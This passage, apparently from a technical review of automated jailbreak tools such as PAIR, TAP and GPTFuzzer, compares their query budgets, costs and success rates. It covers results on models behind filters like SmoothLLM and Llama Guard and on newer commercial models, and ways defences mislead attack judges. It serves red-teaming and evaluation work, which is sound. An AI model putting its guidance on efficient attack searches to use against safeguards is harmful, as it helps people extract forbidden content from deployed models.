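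Running streams in parallel adds queries that these averages leave out. A tester who starts 30 streams at once to save time will send at least 30 queries per objective, because every stream sends a prompt in the first round even if the first prompt succeeds. An average of 10.0 is possible only if the streams ran one after another or the count stopped at the first success.

### Fuzzing spreads its queries over many questions

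When Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on one question at a time, with a limit of 500 queries, the average number of queries ranged from 22 with the best seeds to 359 with the failed ones. They don't state whether these averages include questions the fuzzer failed to solve. With the best seeds, it solved every question, so the average is the same either way. With the failed seeds, it solved only 21 of 46, so the average over all 46 questions was 359 if the reported figure includes failures and about 436 if it doesn't.

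In the test on 100 questions at once, the 50,000 queries covered 500 templates, so the fuzzer needed only 500 rewrites, though the judge still had to evaluate all 50,000 replies. PAIR, by contrast, calls its attacker model before every query.

GPTFuzzer used 500 queries per question and PAIR used 90, but GPTFuzzer needed fewer queries per success on Llama-2. Its five best templates together worked on 87% of the questions, or about 575 queries for each question solved, compared with roughly 2,200 for PAIR. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different questions and judges, and GPTFuzzer began with templates written by people. It does suggest that allowing more queries per question can reduce the number needed per success on a resistant target.

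The templates also remain usable after the search. Trying five of them on a new question takes at most five queries, so the total per question for a set of n questions is about

50,000 / n + 5.

That is 505 queries per question for 100 questions, 55 for 1,000 and 10 for 10,000. PAIR uses about 89 queries per objective on Llama-2, so against a target like that, the fuzzer sends fewer queries in total once there are about 600 questions. This assumes that the templates work about as well on new questions as on the old ones.

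A single search can also cover several targets. Yu and colleagues searched on three models at once with a limit of 80,000 queries, enough for about 267 templates at 300 queries each. When a developer updates a target, retesting the five templates on 100 questions takes at most 500 queries. If the templates no longer work, the developer needs a new search to find out whether the weakness is gone.

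### Time and money for 100 objectives

The next table scales the ceilings up to a scan of 100 objectives. The times assume one query a second and exclude the time taken by the attacker model and the judge.

| Search | Queries per objective, at most | Queries for 100 objectives, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, older PyRIT class | 3 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| PAIR, newer PyRIT class | 15 | 1,500 | 25 minutes |
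| TAP, PyRIT defaults | about 27 | 2,700 | 45 minutes |
| PAIR, 2024 paper | 90 | 9,000 | 2.5 hours |
| TAP, paper and garak defaults | 340 | 34,000 | 9.4 hours |
| GPTFuzzer, one question at a time | 500 | 50,000 | 13.9 hours |

The actual number of queries is far lower on an easy target. Based on its published averages, TAP would send about 1,600 queries to GPT-4o for 100 objectives, but about 11,600 to Claude 3 Opus.

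Chao and colleagues reported in 2024 that PAIR took an average of $0.026 and 34 seconds on Vicuna. They describe these figures both as averages over all objectives and as the cost of finding a successful jailbreak. If the averages cover all objectives, 100 objectives cost $2.60. If they cover only successes, each of the ten queries per success costs about $0.0026, including its attacker call, and the 1,960 queries for 100 objectives cost about $5. At that rate, scanning a target that resisted every attack would cost about $23.

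Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP cost less than $3 per request on each of six commercial targets, with GPT-4 as the evaluator and judge. Scanning one target for 100 objectives would have cost less than $300. Comparing this figure with PAIR's doesn't show which method is more efficient, because PAIR's figure is for small open-weight models, while TAP's includes an expensive judge and expensive targets.

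These prices are more than two years old, so a tester has to estimate the current cost from the number of tokens. Both papers limited the target's replies to 150 tokens. At that length, 9,000 replies come to 1.35 million tokens, or $13.50 at an example price of $10 per million. A model that reasons before it answers might produce 2,000 tokens per reply, and the same scan would then cost $180. Cutting replies short saves money, but the judge may miss forbidden content that would have come later.

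The attacker model's share grows with depth because it rereads its earlier attempts each round. In a three-round stream, it reads none in the first round, one in the second and two in the third, for a total of three. Along a ten-round branch, the total is 45. garak's default setting appears to keep only the latest attempt, which would avoid most of this reading but give the attacker model less to learn from. GPTFuzzer also used many tokens outside the target. Yu and colleagues used over 300 million ChatGPT tokens to develop and test it, though ChatGPT was the target in some of those experiments.

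Running calls in parallel shortens a scan but doesn't reduce the number of queries. If PAIR's ten queries in 34 seconds ran one after another, each took 3.4 seconds, and 9,000 would take 8.5 hours. With all 30 streams of an objective running at once, each objective would take only as long as three queries, and the scan would take about 17 minutes. TAP also allows parallel calls within a round, but its ten rounds have to run in order.

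PyRIT works on one objective at a time by default. A tester can raise this limit, but Microsoft describes it as applying to attacks, not individual queries. A default TAP search may send six prompts together in one round, so ten simultaneous searches could send 60 queries at once.

### Rate limits, blocked accounts and permission

Providers limit how many requests an account may send per minute, and a scan can hit the limit on the judge's account before the target's. Yu and colleagues often hit this limit when they tested GPT-4 as a judge, and had to wait.

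A request that fails because of a rate limit gives no information about the target, so the scanner should record it as an error, not a refusal, and retry it later. The tester also needs to know how many queries got a real reply. If a search uses its limit of 90 queries and 60 of them fail with errors, only 30 have tested the target.

To reduce the number of queries, and with it the risk of a blocked account, Yu and colleagues suggest two alternatives to a live search on the target model. A scan can reuse stored templates, or it can search on another model and transfer the results.

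A developer who tests its own model can arrange higher limits internally. Anyone else should first get written permission and agree on the accounts, the dates and the maximum number of queries. A shop can authorise a test of its chatbot, but if the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company's terms also apply. The terms of the companies that provide the attacker model and the judge apply too, because those models also handle the harmful requests and replies. Agreeing on the test in advance also prevents a block halfway through the scan, which would leave the later objectives untested.

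### Repeating prompts and repeating scans

A single successful reply may be a fluke if the target's replies vary. Checking this takes few queries, because only the successful prompts need repeating. If PAIR succeeds on 48 of 100 objectives, sending each successful prompt ten more times takes 480 queries, about 8% of the roughly 5,800 in the original scan. Repeating the prompts helps a developer decide what to fix first, because it distinguishes a prompt that works nine times in ten from one that worked only once.

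Repeating a whole scan shows how much the success rate varies by chance. With 100 fixed objectives and independent random outcomes, the standard deviation between runs is at most five percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and at most three when it is near 90%.

Five full runs take five times as many queries as one, up to 45,000 with PAIR's 2024 settings. The tester should average the five success rates. Counting an objective as a success if any run achieved it would amount to one scan with a budget of 450 queries per objective, and the larger budget alone would raise the rate.

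Mehrotra and colleagues considered asking the judge for several verdicts on each reply during a TAP search, but expected this to lengthen the search considerably for little benefit. It makes more sense to repeat verdicts after the search, when far fewer replies need checking, and take a majority vote.

### What a result of zero means

In 2024, PAIR sent Claude-2 up to 9,000 queries, at most 90 for each of 100 objectives, and recorded no successes. If the objectives were a random sample of a larger set, zero successes would mean with 95% confidence that the same test would succeed on less than about 3% of that set. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), often approximated as 3/n, where n is the number of objectives, not the number of queries, because 90 attempts at one objective reveal little about the others. Public test sets are not random samples of what users ask, so the 3% is only a guide.

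The limit also applies only to the same attacker model, budget and judge. PAIR's success rate of zero would not have led a developer to expect GPTFuzzer's rate of more than 90% on Claude 2, although that test probably used an earlier version of the model.

If a scan finds no weakness for a single objective, the strength of that evidence depends on how many queries it used. Suppose that each query independently has a 1% chance of exposing a weakness. A search with PyRIT's three-query PAIR class would miss it 97% of the time, and PyRIT's default TAP search would miss it 76% of the time. A 90-query search would miss it 40% of the time, and a 340-query search 3%. Real attempts are not independent, so the larger searches may miss weaknesses more often than this calculation predicts.

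With a fixed number of queries, a tester has to choose between more objectives and longer searches. The 9,000 queries could cover 300 objectives with 30 queries each. If none succeeded, the 3% limit would fall to 1%, but the chance of missing the 1% weakness on any one objective would rise from 40% to 74%. Longer searches suit a tester who worries more about a few serious failures than about the overall rate.

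A scan can also find nothing because the test is broken. The attacker model may have refused to write prompts, the topic check may have rejected everything, or the judge may have missed the successes. One safeguard is to run the same set-up on a target known to fail. For the marigold test, the tester could use a copy of the chatbot with no instruction to protect the code word. If the scan finds nothing there either, the zero on the real chatbot is not evidence that it protects the code word.

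The same faults can appear in the logs. A TAP search counts as a failure in the success rate whether it ran to its limit or ended after a dozen queries because every new prompt was off topic. A report of zero successes should therefore give the number of queries that reached the target for each objective, along with the budget.

Even a well-run scan shows only what an attacker with the same budget could do. At the 2024 prices, a failed PAIR search cost about 23 cents, so ten times as many attempts would have cost about $2.30. If a scan finds no successful attacks, a developer can reasonably conclude that the method rarely succeeds within that budget, but an attacker who cares about one objective can afford to keep trying.

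## What these methods find on current models and behind defences

Most of the results so far come from models tested without a filter. Commercial applications often add one, and newer models have replaced those tested in 2023 and 2024.

### Early tests behind defences

In 2024, Chao and colleagues sent PAIR's prompts to targets behind two defences. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, randomly changes about a tenth of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the target's ten replies. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability, including gibberish such as GCG's suffixes.

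| Target | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | PAIR, perplexity filter | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | GCG, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 39% | 81% | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GCG's suffixes almost stopped working behind either defence. PAIR's prompts held up better, probably because an ordinary sentence keeps its meaning when a few letters change and looks normal to a filter. The exception was GPT-3.5, where the filter alone cut PAIR's success from 51% to 17%. The filter checks only the prompt, so either PAIR's prompts for GPT-3.5 were stranger than those for the other targets, or some of them failed when they were run again.

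Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP and PAIR on targets behind Llama Guard, which checked each prompt and reply. If it labelled them unsafe, the program returned a refusal instead of the reply. TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4 (90% without the guard) and on 44% with Claude 3 Opus (60% without it). PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell further, from 60% to 39%. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded about as often with the guard as without it, but used an average of 50 queries instead of 16.

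PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 48% behind Llama Guard. A guard that can only turn replies into refusals should not make a model easier to attack, so the two runs must have differed for some other reason, such as chance. Smaller changes in these results are therefore weak evidence about Llama Guard's effect.

A success behind the guard also requires GPT-4 to score the reply 10 out of 10 while Llama Guard classifies it as safe. Because the two classifiers disagree in these cases, some of the remaining successes may be harmless replies that GPT-4 misjudged.

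### Replaying prompts and searching again

Chao and colleagues found their prompts on undefended targets and then replayed them against the defences, while Mehrotra and colleagues ran the whole search against the defended target.

Suppose PAIR has found one working prompt for each of 50 objectives, and a new filter blocks 60% of working prompts at random. Replaying the 50 prompts would succeed on 20 objectives. A live search treats a blocked prompt as a refusal and continues. If it would produce three working prompts per objective within its budget, at least one gets past the filter 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so about 39 objectives succeed. The attacker model also receives the refusals as input and may adapt to them, which this calculation ignores. Replaying prompts is useful for checking whether a defence stops known attacks, but it overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying.

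Replaying finished attacks against a defence is still common. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied several filters only to the final prompts or replies from attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A perplexity filter blocked none of the successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 cut TAP's success rate from 76% to 33% when it checked the prompts and to 23% when it checked the replies. A filter based on Jev, a model that rates replies on several criteria at once, cut the rate to 4%.

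The Jev result is less impressive than it looks because the filter is itself a judge, and it blocks the kind of reply that the final judge counts as a success. The test shows that the two judges mostly agree, but not what a search would find if it used feedback on which replies the filter blocked.

A live search can also overcount its successes, because a defence can mislead the loop's judge. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes tests of PAIR and GPTFuzzer on two targets, with 50 objectives each. Against a defence that detected and blocked attacks, PAIR reported 8 successes on one target and 12 on the other, but a later check confirmed only 5 on each. GPTFuzzer reported 23 and 22, of which the check confirmed 10 on each.

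When the researchers then had the defence return harmless replies that looked like compliance, PAIR reported 43 and 47 successes out of 50, none of them real. A scanner that relied on its own judge would have rated the better-defended system as highly vulnerable.

### Results on newer models

Five studies give figures for newer targets. The largest, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks, including TAP and GPTFuzzer, under fixed query budgets. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests, including PAIR, on more than 120 models. Tan and colleagues used PAIR and TAP as baselines for their own method, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* used TAP as a baseline for its method.

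| Target | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer | Most queries per objective | Judge | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% | 8.5% | – | PAIR 96, TAP 24 | four of five models | *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% | 5.0% | – | same | same | same |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 8.8% | – | TAP 24 | same | same |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | – | 10 | HarmBench classifier | Tan and colleagues |
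| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | – | 10 | same | same |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | – | 10 | same | same |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 17% | 1% | 80 | HarmBench classifier | Luo and Han |
| GPT-4o | – | 36% | 34% | 80 | same | same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | – | – | – | gpt-oss-120b | Deniz and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | – | – | – | same | same |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 62% | – | – | – | same | same |
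| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | – | – | – | same | same |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | – | – | – | same | same |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | – | – | – | same | same |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 41–94% | – | 249 | gpt-oss-120b | *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* |

Deniz and colleagues report the share of attacks that each model resisted, so the table shows 100% minus their figures. In their results, "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3" refer to the small variants GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Franco's two PAIR runs covered only part of the request set. The TAP limits of 24 and 249 follow from the settings in the two studies.

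None of the five studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, though Franco's study used one GPT-6 model as a judge. The newest commercial OpenAI and Google targets in the table are small models, which may be easier or harder to attack than the flagships.

The rates are comparable only within a study. Under Tan and colleagues' settings, TAP succeeded more than four times as often on GPT-4.1 mini as on Claude Haiku 5.5. Reasoning alone evidently does not make a model resistant. In Deniz and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded 89% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 12% on gpt-oss-120b, and both models reason before they answer. Luo and Han switched reasoning off in every target that offered it, so their results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

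Franco's rates are low partly because the judging was strict. An attack counted only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's own scorer had flagged on Opus 4.8. By that scorer's count, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

The rates also depend on how often each model replies. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the TAP and persuasion prompts, Fable 5 to 56% and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among prompts that got a reply, TAP's success rate was 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP therefore came from replying less often. That still protects against misuse, but it could also mean that the model rejects more legitimate requests.

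Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust across the two kinds of attack that all three faced. A single persuasive rewrite, with no feedback from the target, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, almost as often as TAP, compared with 0.4% on Fable 5. A developer can't assume that a good result carries over to the next version. The size of the change is uncertain because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model.

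### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues' finding that success drops once the target outperforms the attacker has a numerical form. For any share p, let logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the attacker scores a on MMLU-Pro and the target scores t, the median trend across their targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79.

The strongest attackers tested scored about 62%. The formula predicts that they would succeed on 31% of objectives against a target with the same score, 9% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%. An objective counts as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the rates are for the best of four attack methods for each pair of models.

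Panfilov and colleagues checked the approach on models they had left out when fitting the trend. A curve from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But the median trend excludes four early Llama models, including Llama-2, which were much more robust than their test scores predicted. The formula measures the target's general ability, so it can miss protection added by safety training.

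The trend suggests that a scanner with a fixed attacker model gets weaker every year, even if its code still runs. garak's GPT-2 attacker is the extreme case, but Vicuna-13B, from 2023, also still appears in new papers. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, replacing Mixtral with Vicuna-13B as the attacker lowered PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 37% and TAP's from 76% to 32%. The swap also put PAIR ahead of TAP, so a comparison of the two methods with one attacker may not hold for another.

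*DoubtProbe* (2026) tests a defence against an old attacker, PAIR with Vicuna-13B. The attacker never reached the usual success score of 10, so the paper also counts a 9 as a success. The lower threshold makes the test harder for the defence but does not make the attacker any stronger.

However, a model's general ability only roughly predicts its strength as an attacker. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* tested five attacker models with TAP on gpt-oss-120b, using 50 requests and three runs each.

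| Attacker model | TAP success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 89% | 37 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 56 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41% | 69 |

Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, did far better as an attacker than Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Llama always refused to help with one of the 50 requests, but that explains only two percentage points of the gap. The target model also served as the judge, so some of the successes may reflect its mistakes as a judge. However, the same model filled both roles in all five tests, and the success rate still more than doubled between the weakest attacker and the strongest.

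He et al. measured a much lower 22.5% on the same target, but with a different attacker (Qwen2.5-7B), different requests and a different judge. A developer who saw only that figure might have called the model fairly robust.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Multi-turn methods such as Crescendo start with harmless questions and approach the objective over several messages, so they might find more vulnerabilities than PAIR and TAP do with single prompts.

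When Panfilov and colleagues gave the methods equal query budgets, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP but had a higher success rate on the more robust targets. They suggest that Crescendo did so well in its original paper because that paper used GPT-4 as the attacker model. If so, part of the reported advantage of conversational attacks came from a better attacker.

An equal query budget also favours single prompts, because with 25 queries a tester can try 25 separate prompts but hold only five conversations of five turns. That comparison makes sense if the number of queries limits the tester. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether users can get a model to misbehave over a long conversation.

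Crescendo's results on robust targets suggest that multi-turn tests matter most for models that resist single-prompt attacks. Those results come from models released by 2025, so the size of the difference on late-2026 models is still unknown.

### Real robustness or a weak test

A low success rate can mean that the target resists the attack or that the attack is poor, and results on easier targets help show which. In Deniz and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded on 95% of objectives with GPT-4o and 98% with Llama 3.3 70B, so its 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to come from a broken tool or a judge that misses everything.

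The capability gap could still explain a low success rate on a strong model, but it does not explain every low rate in that test. PAIR succeeded only 3% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, which suggests that safety training was the reason. The model responded properly to 78% of harmless requests, averaged over four test sets, so it was not refusing everything.

Luo and Han ran a control that most studies lack by sending each request up to 80 times without a jailbreak. They tested TAP and GPTFuzzer with the same budget and judge.

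| Target | TAP | GPTFuzzer | Plain request, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 75% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama-2 | 34% | 39% | 9% |
| Llama-3 | 33% | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 34% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 1% | 9% |

On GPT-4o, both methods clearly beat repetition. On Vicuna, repetition beat both, and on Llama-3, TAP led by only six points. On Claude Sonnet 4, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 1% of requests, while plain requests succeeded on 9%, so the templates seem to have made the model more likely to refuse. In the same study, three well-known persona templates also did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding on at most 1%. Luo and Han think that newer models have learned to recognise such personas. That could also apply to GPTFuzzer, whose original seeds include templates from the same era.

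TAP's 17% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 also understates how vulnerable the model was. A method with fixed templates and no attacker model succeeded on 60% of the same requests, with at most 36 queries each. Fixed templates don't always do better than TAP, though. Franco tried a different set on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they worked less than 0.2% of the time, far less often than TAP.

TAP succeeded on 15% of requests with Claude Haiku 5.5 when given 10 queries, and on 25% when given 40, so the 15% partly reflects the 10-query limit. If a success rate stays flat as the budget grows, the target may be robust to that method, or the attacker model may be repeating itself. Reading some of the later prompts would show which.

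The replies can also show that a test was weak. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with another small model as both attacker and judge. A safety classifier rated 53% of the replies to plain requests as safe, compared with 68% of the replies to PAIR's prompts, so the attack had apparently made the model safer.

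Over the same change, replies with typical refusal phrases fell from 52% to 13%. The model refused much less often but gave harmless answers, which suggests that many of PAIR's prompts no longer asked for the forbidden content. Kim and colleagues also sent these prompts to the model with their defence switched on, and the classifier rated 91% of the replies as safe, compared with 90% for plain requests. The defence clearly helped with plain requests, but the PAIR result adds little evidence that it works, because the prompts had already done worse than plain requests on the undefended model and PAIR never searched for prompts against the defended one.
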